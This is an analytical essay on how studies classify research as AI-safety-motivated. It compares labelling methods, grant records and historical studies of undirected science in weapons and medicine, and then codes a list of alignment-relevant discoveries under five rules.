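If a labeller marks 100 papers as safety research, is right about 60 of them and misses 40 other safety papers, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. Alex and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for "safety research" and "not safety research". They counted a label as correct if Riedel and Deibel had given the paper the same label.

| Labeller | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, a large language model from 2020 | 0.656 |
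| GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor | 0.612 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.609 |
| AdaBoost, an older method based on counting words and phrases | 0.556 |
| Giving every paper the same label | 0.344 |

The bottom row is for a labeller that always gives the same label, and it helps in judging the other rows. If a share *p* of the papers has that label, F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for that label and zero for the other, so the average is *p*/(1 + *p*). A score of 0.344 means that *p* was about 0.52. The two labels were therefore almost equally common, and tossing a coin would have scored about 0.50. The crowdworkers did only a little better than that, although they averaged 0.735 across all 11 tasks.

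GPT-3's lead over the crowdworkers is weak evidence that it classifies papers better. The crowdworkers labelled only 100 papers, so chance could easily have moved their score by 0.05. Their poor score still needs explaining, because they were careful and had written instructions and 50 examples.

Alex and colleagues suggest that the task requires expertise in AI safety, which is plausible. The labels may also have been hard to reproduce. Riedel wrote in the dataset's documentation that the criteria were subjective and that there were undoubtedly mistakes in applying them. One of the 50 examples is a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom about how often cosmic accidents, such as the collapse of the vacuum, might destroy a planet. Its abstract doesn't mention AI, but Riedel and Deibel labelled it as research on the safety of transformative AI. They rejected a paper on how rarely intelligent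 life evolves. For some other examples, the crowdworkers had a title but no abstract.

Having safety researchers label the same papers would help to separate these explanations. If they agreed with one another but not with the database, the database's labels would be wrong. If they also disagreed with one another, the problem would be the criteria, and using labelers with more expertise wouldn't fix it.

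*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports the first model to beat the crowdworkers' average across the 11 tasks, with 75.8% against their 73.5%. Because these scores are averages, the model could still have done poorly on the paper-labelling task. Even a perfect score on that task would only mean that a model had learned to label papers as Riedel and Deibel did, including their mistakes.

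### Screening for a broader motive

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also screened papers by motive, but they included any paper that stated a need for safe AI and ended up with 383. They found most candidates by searching two large indexes of academic papers for terms such as "machine learning" combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found the rest by following citations from 11 influential papers.

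The highly cited papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh single out include the test on corrupted images that Riedel and Deibel had left out, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". The second is a surprising paper to pass a test of stated motive, because it names nobody whom the errors might hurt. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh presumably counted the authors' wish to fix the flaw as a need for safe AI.

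The search terms also influenced the result. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it copes well with bad data, whether or not its failure would harm anyone. The biggest group in the review was research on noise and outliers, including an article in the *Journal of Process Control* about making predictions when some of the data are abnormal. Safety may have motivated that article, but a search for "robust" would have found it either way.

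Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh asked whether published research fits the common idea that AI safety is about human extinction. Kasirzadeh later argued in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that this idea sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's brittle systems. Their review is good evidence that a lot of research addresses more ordinary failures, but weaker evidence of how common each kind of motive is. As they acknowledge, it leaves out the online forums where people who worry about catastrophe publish much of their work. Riedel and Deibel had included 161 posts from three such forums. Some of the difference between the two collections therefore comes from where the labellers looked, and would remain even if they had agreed on what counts as a motive.

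### Sorting by subject

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University defines AI safety research by subject, as research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few bad side effects in real use. The "intended functions" are what the people who build or deploy a system want it to do, so the definition doesn't depend on the researcher's motive.

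| Usually counts as AI safety | Usually doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples and other work on robustness | Most research on privacy in machine learning |
| Explaining what AI systems do | Research agendas |
| Unwanted bias | Arguments about what fairness means |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Using AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as detecting computer intrusions |

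"Intriguing properties of neural networks" would probably count under this definition because it is partly about adversarial examples. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably not, because it is a research agenda. A coder who classified papers by stated motive would exclude the first and include the second.

ETO's rules also exclude a paper that merely adds a short assessment of its social impact. This makes sense when counting papers by topic, but such an assessment may be the only place where an author mentions a safety motive. Treating these labels as evidence of motive would mean assuming that every researcher on adversarial examples wants to prevent harm and that most privacy researchers do not.

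Staff at Georgetown labelled a set of articles by hand and refined the definition as they went. The team then wrote simple rules to predict the labels from keywords and other clues, and kept the rules whose positive predictions were right at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a much larger set, trained a classifier on that set and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in their collection.

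DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reported that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 counted as safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later reported fast growth, with an especially big jump in 2023. The team considered the year of publication, among other clues, when deciding which papers counted. If this made recent papers more likely to count, it would have exaggerated the growth somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 2023 jump.

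### Every paper at three conferences

In 2026 another team used a language model to classify 55,794 papers, which was every paper that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. NeurIPS had not yet taken place that year. The model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- the safety of frontier AI, including misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explanation
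- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended (457) and adversarial robustness (298).

This is closer to narrow safety than ETO's definition is, because research on bias has its own class. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) similarly separates research on deceptive systems and existential risk, which it calls safety, from research on present harms, which it calls ethics.

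The model classified only nine papers from 2019 as safety papers. Birhane and colleagues' sample of 100 highly cited papers included 12 on adversarial robustness from 2018 and 2019, and many less cited papers covered the same topic, so the model must have put most of that research in other classes. An abstract about errors in image recognition doesn't look much like one about frontier AI, whatever the motive for the research.

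To find connections to safety organisations, the team then searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a model check every match. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve had a connection. The share was five of nine papers in 2019 and 150 of 954, or about 16%, in 2026. The team thought they had missed around a tenth of the connections, which would hardly change these shares.

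Most of the recent growth therefore came from people with no visible link to the organisations on the list. Concern about AI may have spread to researchers who didn't need support from a safety organisation. Or topics such as training a model to follow instructions may have become normal parts of machine learning, which people study because they are interesting or because companies want better products. If the second explanation is right, many of these 2026 papers could later turn out to be unforeseen payoffs. The counts are consistent with both explanations, because a doctoral student can worry about catastrophe without a grant from a listed organisation.

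Researchers' wording may also have changed. Critch and Krueger explained in 2020 why researchers might leave catastrophe out of their papers. As safety became respectable and funded, researchers had more reason to mention it, and a model that classifies papers by their abstracts would count more safety papers even if nobody's aims had changed.

Researchers can leave a safety motive out of a paper, but they can also claim one they don't have, which the counts ignore. For *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, Corm (2026) started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read those it confidently identified as safety research. The database grew to almost 4,000 papers. Corm believes that the vast majority of papers come from people whose goal is to get citations and good academic jobs, not to reduce the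 danger from AI. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and Corm is a former trader who had only recently taken up the subject.

### What an employer can show

Labelling papers by the researcher's employer still requires finding the papers, though it looks easier than judging them one at a time. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used Google's Gemini model to classify research posts from AI companies. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site, which Finke's program seemed to have missed. As a result, Anthropic, which presents safety as central to its work, appeared to do less safety research than it did. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, people checked and corrected the categories a model had assigned, but some papers were still hard to place because they touched on several areas.

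A complete list wouldn't establish the motive either. Riedel expected most of the database's inconsistencies to involve OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley. All three described safety as at least part of their purpose but also did plenty of other research. An employer's name is better evidence when the employer does only safety research, though even then someone may have joined for the salary or the interesting colleagues.

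Labellers who rely on public sources can miss some work and the motives behind it. Arb Research, which mapped the field in 2025, concedes that its map mostly captures work on problems that people already know how to write papers about. A company may also have hired someone for safety reasons and published nothing that reveals those reasons.

### What a grant can show

Funders often publish a reason for each grant, and these reasons are the clearest evidence of institutional motive. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the most common philanthropic funder of the safety papers in the 2026 conference classification. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of them, and the next most common appears in ten.

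It has paid for a good deal of research on adversarial examples and robustness. These ten grants come to about $4.5 million:

| Researcher | University | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 |
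| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 |
| Aditi Raghunathan (postdoctoral) | UC Berkeley | $87,829 |

Open Philanthropy describes Madry's grant as support for research on "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety" and files it under potential risks from advanced AI. So the funder's motive was safety, apparently in the narrow sense.

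The same phrase appears in the descriptions of seven other grants, and Jia's has a slightly longer version. Nine proposals from different research groups are unlikely to have used the same words, so the phrase is probably the funder's. University staff reviewed several of the descriptions before publication, including Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Adversarial Robustness Research Dimitris Tsipras*. That suggests the universities did not object to the wording, but a researcher can accept it without sharing the aim.

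Open Philanthropy's description of its grant for Raghunathan's research at Berkeley mentioned safety. Its description of her later grant at Carnegie Mellon did not, and called the subject adversarial examples. The change in wording is poor evidence that she had stopped caring about safety.

Kolter's case shows how much labels can differ. Birhane and colleagues found no societal need in the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing that Kolter wrote with Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld. Riedel expected to drop it from the database as too near-term. Yet Open Philanthropy funded Kolter's research on robustness as part of its work on advanced AI. All three labels are correct because the first describes what the paper contains, the second what would have happened without worries about transformative AI, and the third why Open Philanthropy funded research on the same subject.

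The date of a grant also matters, because a grant can't have motivated research that was already finished. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Jia's award to August 2021, about eight years after the paper that made adversarial examples famous. A later funder may have chosen a topic because its usefulness had become apparent, in which case the grant is a sign that the earlier research had an unforeseen benefit, not evidence against it.

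A grant is better evidence on the counterfactual test if the work depended on it. Open Philanthropy reimbursed Steinhardt and three others $2,351 for computing costs because it believed this would speed up robustness research. The four researchers might well have found that sum elsewhere. Three years of support for someone starting a career could decide whether the research happens at all, though the grant descriptions don't cover what the researchers would have done without the money.

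Suppose one of these grants leads to a defence that later prevents a catastrophe, though the researcher only wanted to solve a hard problem. The researcher didn't foresee this benefit, but the funder had hoped for something like it, even though its published descriptions don't explain how robustness would make advanced AI safer. The case would support funding researchers who have no safety motive of their own. It would be much weaker support for funding work without a theory of impact, because this funder chose the topic with safety in mind.

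## How studies of medicine and weapons research coded the same question

Governments were arguing about whether to pay for research with no practical aim long before AI safety was a field. From the 1960s on, several groups tried to settle the argument by tracing the research behind inventions that clearly worked and recording whether it had a practical aim. Their estimates of the share that had no practical aim range from well under 1% to about 70%.

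The lowest figure for undirected science comes from the American military. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), written by Colonel Raymond Isenson for the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of defence scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, from the Minuteman missile to a night-vision scope. The teams traced whatever was new since the previous model back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the science events, the researcher seemed to have had a known problem in mind, which leaves only one or two of the 710 events as undirected science.

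The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned a rival study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules. It sorts the events behind them into research without a mission, research with one, and development. About 70% of the events were research without a mission.

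Two medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, were not satisfied with either side's evidence. They explained in *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974) that the people who answered the military study had all analysed their own choice of examples. Comroe and Dripps instead asked physicians and surgeons to name the advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945 that had most helped their patients, then chose 529 key articles behind the top ten advances. They reported in 1976 that 41% of these articles were not clinically oriented.

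Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat that study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They ended up using a different method and reported that between 2% and 21% of the research was basic.

| Study | Starting point | How far back | What counted as undirected or basic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapons and other military equipment | About 1945 for technology, 1935 for science | Science with no identifiable problem behind it | Well under 1% of events |
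| TRACES | Five civilian innovations | The 1850s | Research without a mission | About 70% of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | Articles whose authors never suggest a bearing on human disease | 41% of key articles |
| Grant and colleagues | Five advances in the care of newborns | Four generations of citations, usually about 17 years | Articles in journals classed as basic | 2% to 21% of articles |

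### What the rules measured

Isenson's teams tried to find out what the researchers had wanted. When they could reach the people behind an event, they asked them about their original motives, relying on memories that could be more than 20 years old. They counted science as mission-oriented if it had an "identifiable generic problem" behind it, rather than just a vague chance of being useful. Little science counts as undirected under this rule, because a physicist who wanted to know why a type of radar component kept failing would count as mission-oriented even without caring about weapons.

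Elsewhere in the report, Isenson used "undirected" for small projects, mostly by one or two university researchers, that did not clearly belong to a larger programme run by an agency with a mission. This is closer to a test of institutional motive. A curious scientist's work inside a large military programme would count as directed, and the work of a lone researcher worried about national defence could count as undirected.

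Comroe and Dripps classified articles by stated motive, using a rule that Grant and colleagues quote in full. An article was clinically oriented if its author mentioned, "even briefly", an interest in diagnosing, treating or preventing a disorder, or in explaining its symptoms. The mention could come anywhere except in speculation at the end, and it counted even if all the experiments were on animals or cells. Since a single remark was enough, the 41% of authors who made none is a conservative estimate of the share with no stated clinical purpose.

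Comroe and Dripps also reported that 62% of the key research was basic, and people often quote this figure instead. But they called research basic if the investigator was trying to work out the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the reason. The 62% consists of 37% that was not clinically oriented and 25% that was, so anyone who cites it as the share of undirected research is including a lot of work that aimed to understand a disease.

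Grant and colleagues gave every article the label of its journal, using an existing classification in which *Nature* counts as basic and the *British Medical Journal* as clinical. The label applied whatever the researcher's motive, so a paper in *Nature* would count as basic even if a doctor wrote it to help save premature babies. Grant and colleagues contrast their result with the 62% in their summary and with the 41% in their conclusion, but neither figure comes from a comparable rule.

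Grant and colleagues' percentages are also lower than they need be, because their total includes articles in journals with no classification, which made up more than a third of the articles. Their headline range describes the oldest articles they reached, although their table gives 23%, not 21%, as the highest figure for that group. Without the articles in journals with no classification, that group's range becomes 3% to 39%.

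The journal labels miss perhaps the best example of an unforeseen benefit in these studies. In 1969 the researcher Liggins, who was studying how steroids set off labour in sheep, reported that lambs born early after the treatment had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated lambs died because they could not breathe properly. Doctors now give steroids to women who are likely to give birth too soon. Grant and colleagues describe this case themselves and say nobody could have predicted the outcome at the time. The example is compatible with their low percentages, because unforeseen benefits can be rare and still very large.

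### How far back to look

A study that looks back only a few years will mostly find people who were working on the problem at hand. Open heart surgery needs a machine to take over from the heart and lungs, and the surgeon John Gibbon spent about 15 years trying to develop one. Comroe and Dripps point out that he began in 1934, the year pure heparin became available. Heparin keeps blood from clotting, and physiologists had discovered it while investigating how clotting works. A historian who stops at Gibbon will credit the machine only to directed research and miss the contribution of basic physiology.

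There is no obvious place to stop tracing earlier research after that. Comroe and Dripps follow the electrocardiogram back to 1752, when Benjamin Franklin learned that lightning and the electricity in a battery are the same.

Isenson's teams usually looked back no further than about 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. Their results suggest that this cutoff was too recent to measure undirected research fairly. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Several of the weapons had gone into development in the 1950s, so undirected research done after the cutoff had little time to reach them. Engineers also relied constantly on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but these were far too old to count. Isenson concluded that undirected science becomes useful largely through what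 engineers learn as students.

The dates in TRACES make it possible to estimate how much the time limit matters. By 20 years before an innovation, 70% of the events without a mission had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 had no mission. If TRACES had counted only the last 20 years before each innovation, 21 of those 70 would remain, along with about 19 of the other 30 if they followed the mission-oriented pattern. The share without a mission would fall from 70% to about 53%. Development probably came later than this assumes, which would lower the share a little more. A short time limit therefore explains part of the gap between the two studies, but it can't by itself reduce the share to almost nothing.

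Grant and colleagues began with articles from 1995 to 1999, took the 5% of references that those articles cited most, and repeated this until they had four generations of articles. For two of the five advances, the share of basic research rose as they went back, from 8% to 21% for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies' lungs stay open, and from 11% to 23% for steroids. For these two, a fifth generation would probably have included more basic research. For ultrasound and intravenous feeding, the share never exceeded 6%, and going back made no clear difference.

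### Which inventions to trace

The choice of invention can change the result greatly even when the rule and the coders stay the same. In Comroe and Dripps's data, the share of key articles that were not clinically oriented was 16% for polio prevention and 17% for surgery on blood vessels, but 56% for new diagnostic methods and for drugs that make the body shed excess fluid. Critics and defenders of undirected research could each find a supporting example in this study.

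The military teams counted only what distinguished a weapon from its predecessor, so they were mostly studying improvements. For the Minuteman II missile, for example, they looked for advances since the Minuteman I. The video recorder and the contraceptive pill were new kinds of product, and probably owed more to recent science. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore be real. Undirected research could matter a lot for new kinds of technology and much less for improving existing ones.

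Counting events also gives each one the same weight. Isenson defended this by pointing out that a transistor would be little use in a missile's computer if the other components were still large and heavy. That is reasonable for a single missile, which needs all its parts, but less convincing as a guide to funding, because the transistor, unlike a better way of welding aluminium, changed almost everything that used electronics. Isenson found only two cases, the thermal battery and the transistor (with related devices), in which engineers had learned a fundamentally different way of doing something from recent science.

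Letting clinicians choose the advances removed one source of bias, but Comroe and Dripps still chose the key articles from 137 lists. Outside reviewers checked 42 of these lists and picked an average of 8.4 articles from each, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps. As Grant and colleagues complain, nobody reported how often the two sets of choices matched.

Grant and colleagues gave up on repeating the method partly because they could not decide which earlier knowledge was "essential". A strict definition produced much the same path for every advance, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to the clinic, while a loose one had no natural limit. For example, doctors had known about steroids for years before an analysis combining the results of many trials persuaded them to use the drugs widely. Under the loose definition, the statisticians who had worked out how to combine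 trials had also done essential work for newborn babies.

### What the sponsors wanted

The results of the three older studies suited the people behind them. The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research budget was well spent, and learned that it had paid, directly or indirectly, for 94% of the useful events while funding an estimated 55% to 65% of the country's research. The National Science Foundation learned that research without a mission lay behind most of the events in five well-known innovations. Comroe and Dripps admitted to a "strong personal conviction" that basic research was essential. The editor of the journal that published their 1974 plan urged readers to send it to their representatives in government, although the plan contained no results yet.

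The rules and time limits account for much of the disagreement, and readers can inspect them. None of this shows that anyone manipulated the figures. A sponsor has more influence over which question the researchers ask. The Department of Defense wanted to manage its laboratories better, so its teams asked where recent improvements had come from. In the preface to the final report, the department stated that the study "did not examine the role of basic science". Isenson added that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. By then, according to Comroe and Dripps, a short interim report had already greatly impressed Congress.

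The fourth study fits the pattern less well. Its main funder was a research directorate of Britain's National Health Service, which one might expect to favour clinical work. But its researchers worked for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that had been named as a funder of a growing share of basic research and had paid for Liggins's work on sheep.

### Starting from the grant

All four studies start with a success and work backwards, so they leave out research that led nowhere. Undirected research that produced 40% of the key articles would be a poor investment if it received 80% of the money, but an excellent one if it received 10%. The military study comes closest to comparing results with funding, but it groups research by funder, not by motive.

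Other researchers start with grants and trace what came from them. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, checked whether patents cited articles resulting from US National Institutes of Health grants. They found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants. More recently, Ohid Yaqub and colleagues have looked for results outside a grant's intended area, such as an article about one disease funded by a grant for research on another.

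In these designs, nobody has to guess what a scientist hoped for, because the funder recorded the grant's purpose before the results came in. But as with Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, the label describes the grant rather than the researcher, who may have taken money for one disease expecting all along to learn something about another. Patent citations are also a narrow measure of usefulness, since few people would patent a better way of caring for newborns.

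### What carries over to machine learning

Comroe and Dripps's rule is the easiest to borrow. A coder could call a paper safety-motivated if it mentions an interest in preventing harm from AI anywhere before the closing speculation. The rule would work better for broad safety than for narrow safety. Medical researchers had no reason to be embarrassed about wanting to help patients, so their silence is fairly good evidence that they had no such aim, whereas Critch and Krueger gave several reasons why computer scientists might not mention human extinction. Excluding closing speculation would also matter, since some papers state their larger hopes there, as "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" does.

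The military rule is much less suitable, because it separates research that had a practical purpose from research that had none. Much machine learning research has a practical purpose other than safety, such as making a product more accurate. Isenson's teams would have called that work mission-oriented, but if it later makes AI safer, that benefit is still unforeseen. A coder of machine learning research therefore needs at least three labels: curiosity, safety and some other practical aim. A study showing that purposeful research outperforms curiosity-driven research doesn't show that safety research improves safety more than product research does.

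The time limit may matter less. Adversarial examples went from a puzzle about image recognition in 2013 to part of a safety agenda in 2016, whereas basic research took nine years or more to be used in a weapon. A limit of 10 or 15 years would cover most of the disputed cases, though it would exclude the older mathematics and statistics they depend on.

Choosing the successes is harder for AI safety than it was for medicine or weapons research. Comroe and Dripps could ask doctors which advances had helped their patients, and Isenson's teams could compare a new missile with an old one. Nobody can yet point to a catastrophe that a particular technique prevented, so narrow safety has no agreed list of successes to trace back. A coder could ask the people who test and monitor AI systems which techniques they rely on most. This would keep the choice out of the hands of those arguing about curiosity,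 but it would favour techniques that suit today's systems.

Grants could supply the missing comparison with research that produced nothing useful. Someone could take a few hundred university grants for machine learning, note which the funder had labelled as safety, and count how often safety researchers later used the results. They would have to check by hand what each safety paper took from the work it cited. They would also miss most research done inside companies, where a project may have no grant application or other record of its purpose from before the work began.

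## The same list of discoveries under different coding rules

Anyone who wants to compare coding rules should fix the list of discoveries before looking at motives, because the choice of examples can decide the result in advance. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, compiled a usable list for a different purpose. Leech wanted to show that AI safety was less neglected than its supporters believed, because academics outside the safety community were already doing work that would help. The list appeared three years before Charbel-Raphaël's essay, so Leech can't have chosen the examples to help either side in the dispute about theories of impact. (Leech did declare an interest, as a PhD student arguing that academics contribute a lot.)

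Leech gave these examples of academic work that could help with aligning advanced AI:

- AIXI (2000), a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns from rewards
- Gödel machines (2003), programs that rewrite their own code once they have proved that the change will help
- inverse reinforcement learning (2004 to 2016), which infers what someone wants from how they behave
- imitation learning, which copies a demonstrator's behaviour
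- TAMER (2009), in which a person trains a system by approving or disapproving of what it does
- active reward learning (2014), in which the system chooses which of its actions to ask a person about
- empowerment (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will sense later
- adversarial training (2015), which trains a model on adversarial examples
- Michael Wooldridge's work on game theory and group decisions as foundations for AI

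Adding the five disputed cases brings the list to 14. They are adversarial examples themselves, feature visualization (making pictures that show what a given part of a network responds to), and three ideas from fairness and privacy research: causal mediation analysis, concept erasure and machine unlearning.

This list will give a high share of unforeseen payoffs under most rules, because Leech looked for useful work outside the safety community. It is therefore better suited to showing how much the share depends on the rule than to estimating the share itself.

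### Five rules

Under the first four rules, only a narrow safety motive counts. This matches the narrow payoff Leech had in mind, which was help with controlling artificial general intelligence. The fifth rule is again based on the stated motive, but a broad one is enough, so a broad motive is paired with a narrow payoff.

In the table, U means clearly unmotivated by safety, M means clearly motivated by safety, A means the evidence is ambiguous, and a question mark means there is no evidence. Under the counterfactual test, U means somebody would have done the work even if nobody had worried about AI safety.

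| Entry | Stated motive | Private motive | Institutional motive | Counterfactual test | Broad safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | U | ? | ? | U | U |
| Gödel machines | U | ? | ? | U | U |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, 2004 to 2016 | A | A | A | A | A |
| Imitation learning | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| TAMER | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Active reward learning | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Empowerment | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
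| Adversarial training | U | ? | ? | U | A |
| Wooldridge's work | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Adversarial examples | U | ? | ? | U | U |
| Feature visualization, 2009 to 2018 | A | A | ? | U | A |
| Causal mediation analysis | U | ? | U | U | A |
| Concept erasure | U | ? | ? | U | M |
| Machine unlearning | U | ? | ? | U | M |

Better evidence could turn an A or a question mark into either a U or an M, so both have the same effect on the arithmetic. Let U, A and M now stand for the number of entries of each kind, with the question marks included in A. If *x* of the A entries turn out to be unmotivated, the share of unforeseen payoffs is

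(U + *x*) / (U + A + M).

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to A, the share lies between U/(U + A + M) and (U + A)/(U + A + M).

| Rule | U | A | M | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | 7 | 7 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Private motive | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Institutional motive | 1 | 13 | 0 | 7% | 100% |
| Counterfactual test | 8 | 6 | 0 | 57% | 100% |
| Broad safety | 3 | 9 | 2 | 21% | 86% |

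If papers are classified by private motive, this list gives no information about how common unforeseen payoffs are. At least half of the entries qualify as unforeseen payoffs under a rule based on published text, but the minimum drops to a fifth under a rule that accepts any serious harm as a safety concern.

Leaving out the doubtful entries and reporting U/(U + M) would give 100% for stated motive and 60% for broad safety, but the 60% would rest on five entries. The percentages would also be representative only if the documented cases resemble the others, which is unlikely when people interested in safety have done much of the documenting.

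### Reasons for the codes

Five of Leech's examples have question marks in every column, because Leech offers them as evidence of useful work and doesn't discuss their authors' motives. A coder might guess, probably correctly, that a method for training robots had nothing to do with catastrophe, but a guess isn't enough for a U. Someone who read the papers could fill in the stated-motive column. If none of the five had a stated safety motive, the lowest share under that rule would rise from 50% to 86%.

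AIXI is a clearer case than it may look to a safety researcher today. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), wrote that AI systems should be useful to people, and that their designers usually don't know in advance which goal to give them. This sounds like an early statement of the alignment problem. But Hutter's solution is an agent that takes its rewards as given and maximises them. It weighs up every program that might be producing what it observes, drops those that don't fit, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. (No computer could run it in full.)

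Hutter's stated aim was to define the most intelligent agent possible. Near the end of the 2000 paper, he discussed "the big questions": whether physics is computable, whether evolution has stored something in human genes that no simple program could reproduce, and whether consciousness matters. He did not ask whether such an agent would be dangerous. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he still presented AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. That is consistent with having no safety motive, but most people wouldn't mention a private worry in a technical retrospective. Hutter's institutional motive is unknown because the title page of the 2000 paper gives a street address in Munich and no employer.

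In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) set out to remove the need for people to design problem-solving programs. A Gödel machine has a utility function, which scores its performance, and a part that searches for proofs. It changes its own code only after proving that the change will lead to a higher score than leaving the code alone.

In a later version of the paper, Schmidhuber answered a question about whether the machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one that promised large rewards. He replied that it could do so only if it first proved the replacement useful by its present utility function. U is the better code for this under both stated motive and broad safety, even though safety researchers also want to know whether a self-improving system will keep its original goals. Schmidhuber's guarantee protects any utility function, so it would work equally well for a harmful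 goal. He was also answering other people's questions, in a version that dates from 2006.

Leech's entry for adversarial training probably refers to the method in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", from the end of 2014. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted that paper as safety research on a generous reading of its motive, so adversarial training gets an A under broad safety. Mediation analysis also gets an A, because Vig and colleagues called gender bias a major concern but treated it as a case study. Mediation analysis has the only definite code for institutional motive, because the fellowship and the university initiative that Vig and colleagues thanked had no evident interest in AI catastrophe.

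Concept erasure and machine unlearning change from U to M when broad safety replaces narrow safety, even though the facts about them stay the same. The papers that introduced them discuss biased decisions, private data and polluted training data, which count as safety harms only under the broad definition.

The counterfactual column is mostly not independent of the stated motive. When coders decide that somebody would have done the work anyway, they usually rely on another good reason its authors gave for doing it, and that reason comes from the same text as the stated motive. Feature visualization is a partial exception. Several groups made these visualizations before anyone had published a safety reason for them, so the technique would almost certainly exist without one, whatever the researchers' private motives were.

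### Splitting an entry

Inverse reinforcement learning gets an A under every rule because Leech's dates cover two kinds of research. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is. The inverse version instead infers which reward function would explain someone's behaviour.

In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave two uses for inverse reinforcement learning: learning a skill from an expert, and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down how to trade off one aim against another. Both abstracts present practical or scientific problems and mention no danger from AI.

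*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is at the other end of Leech's range. Its abstract begins by saying that an autonomous system must "pose no unwarranted risks" and so needs to share the values of the people around it. The paper quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong purpose, and cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the long-term consequences for humanity. It also mentions self-driving cars and personal assistants, but the safety motive is plain. Its funders included the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute, both known for their concern about advanced AI, as well as the American military.

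The technique had also changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that the older methods assume the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching, which is often a poor way to teach. They described a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

In the example, the person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would take this as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A person who wants the robot to understand their preferences should therefore sometimes do something that looks slightly worse.

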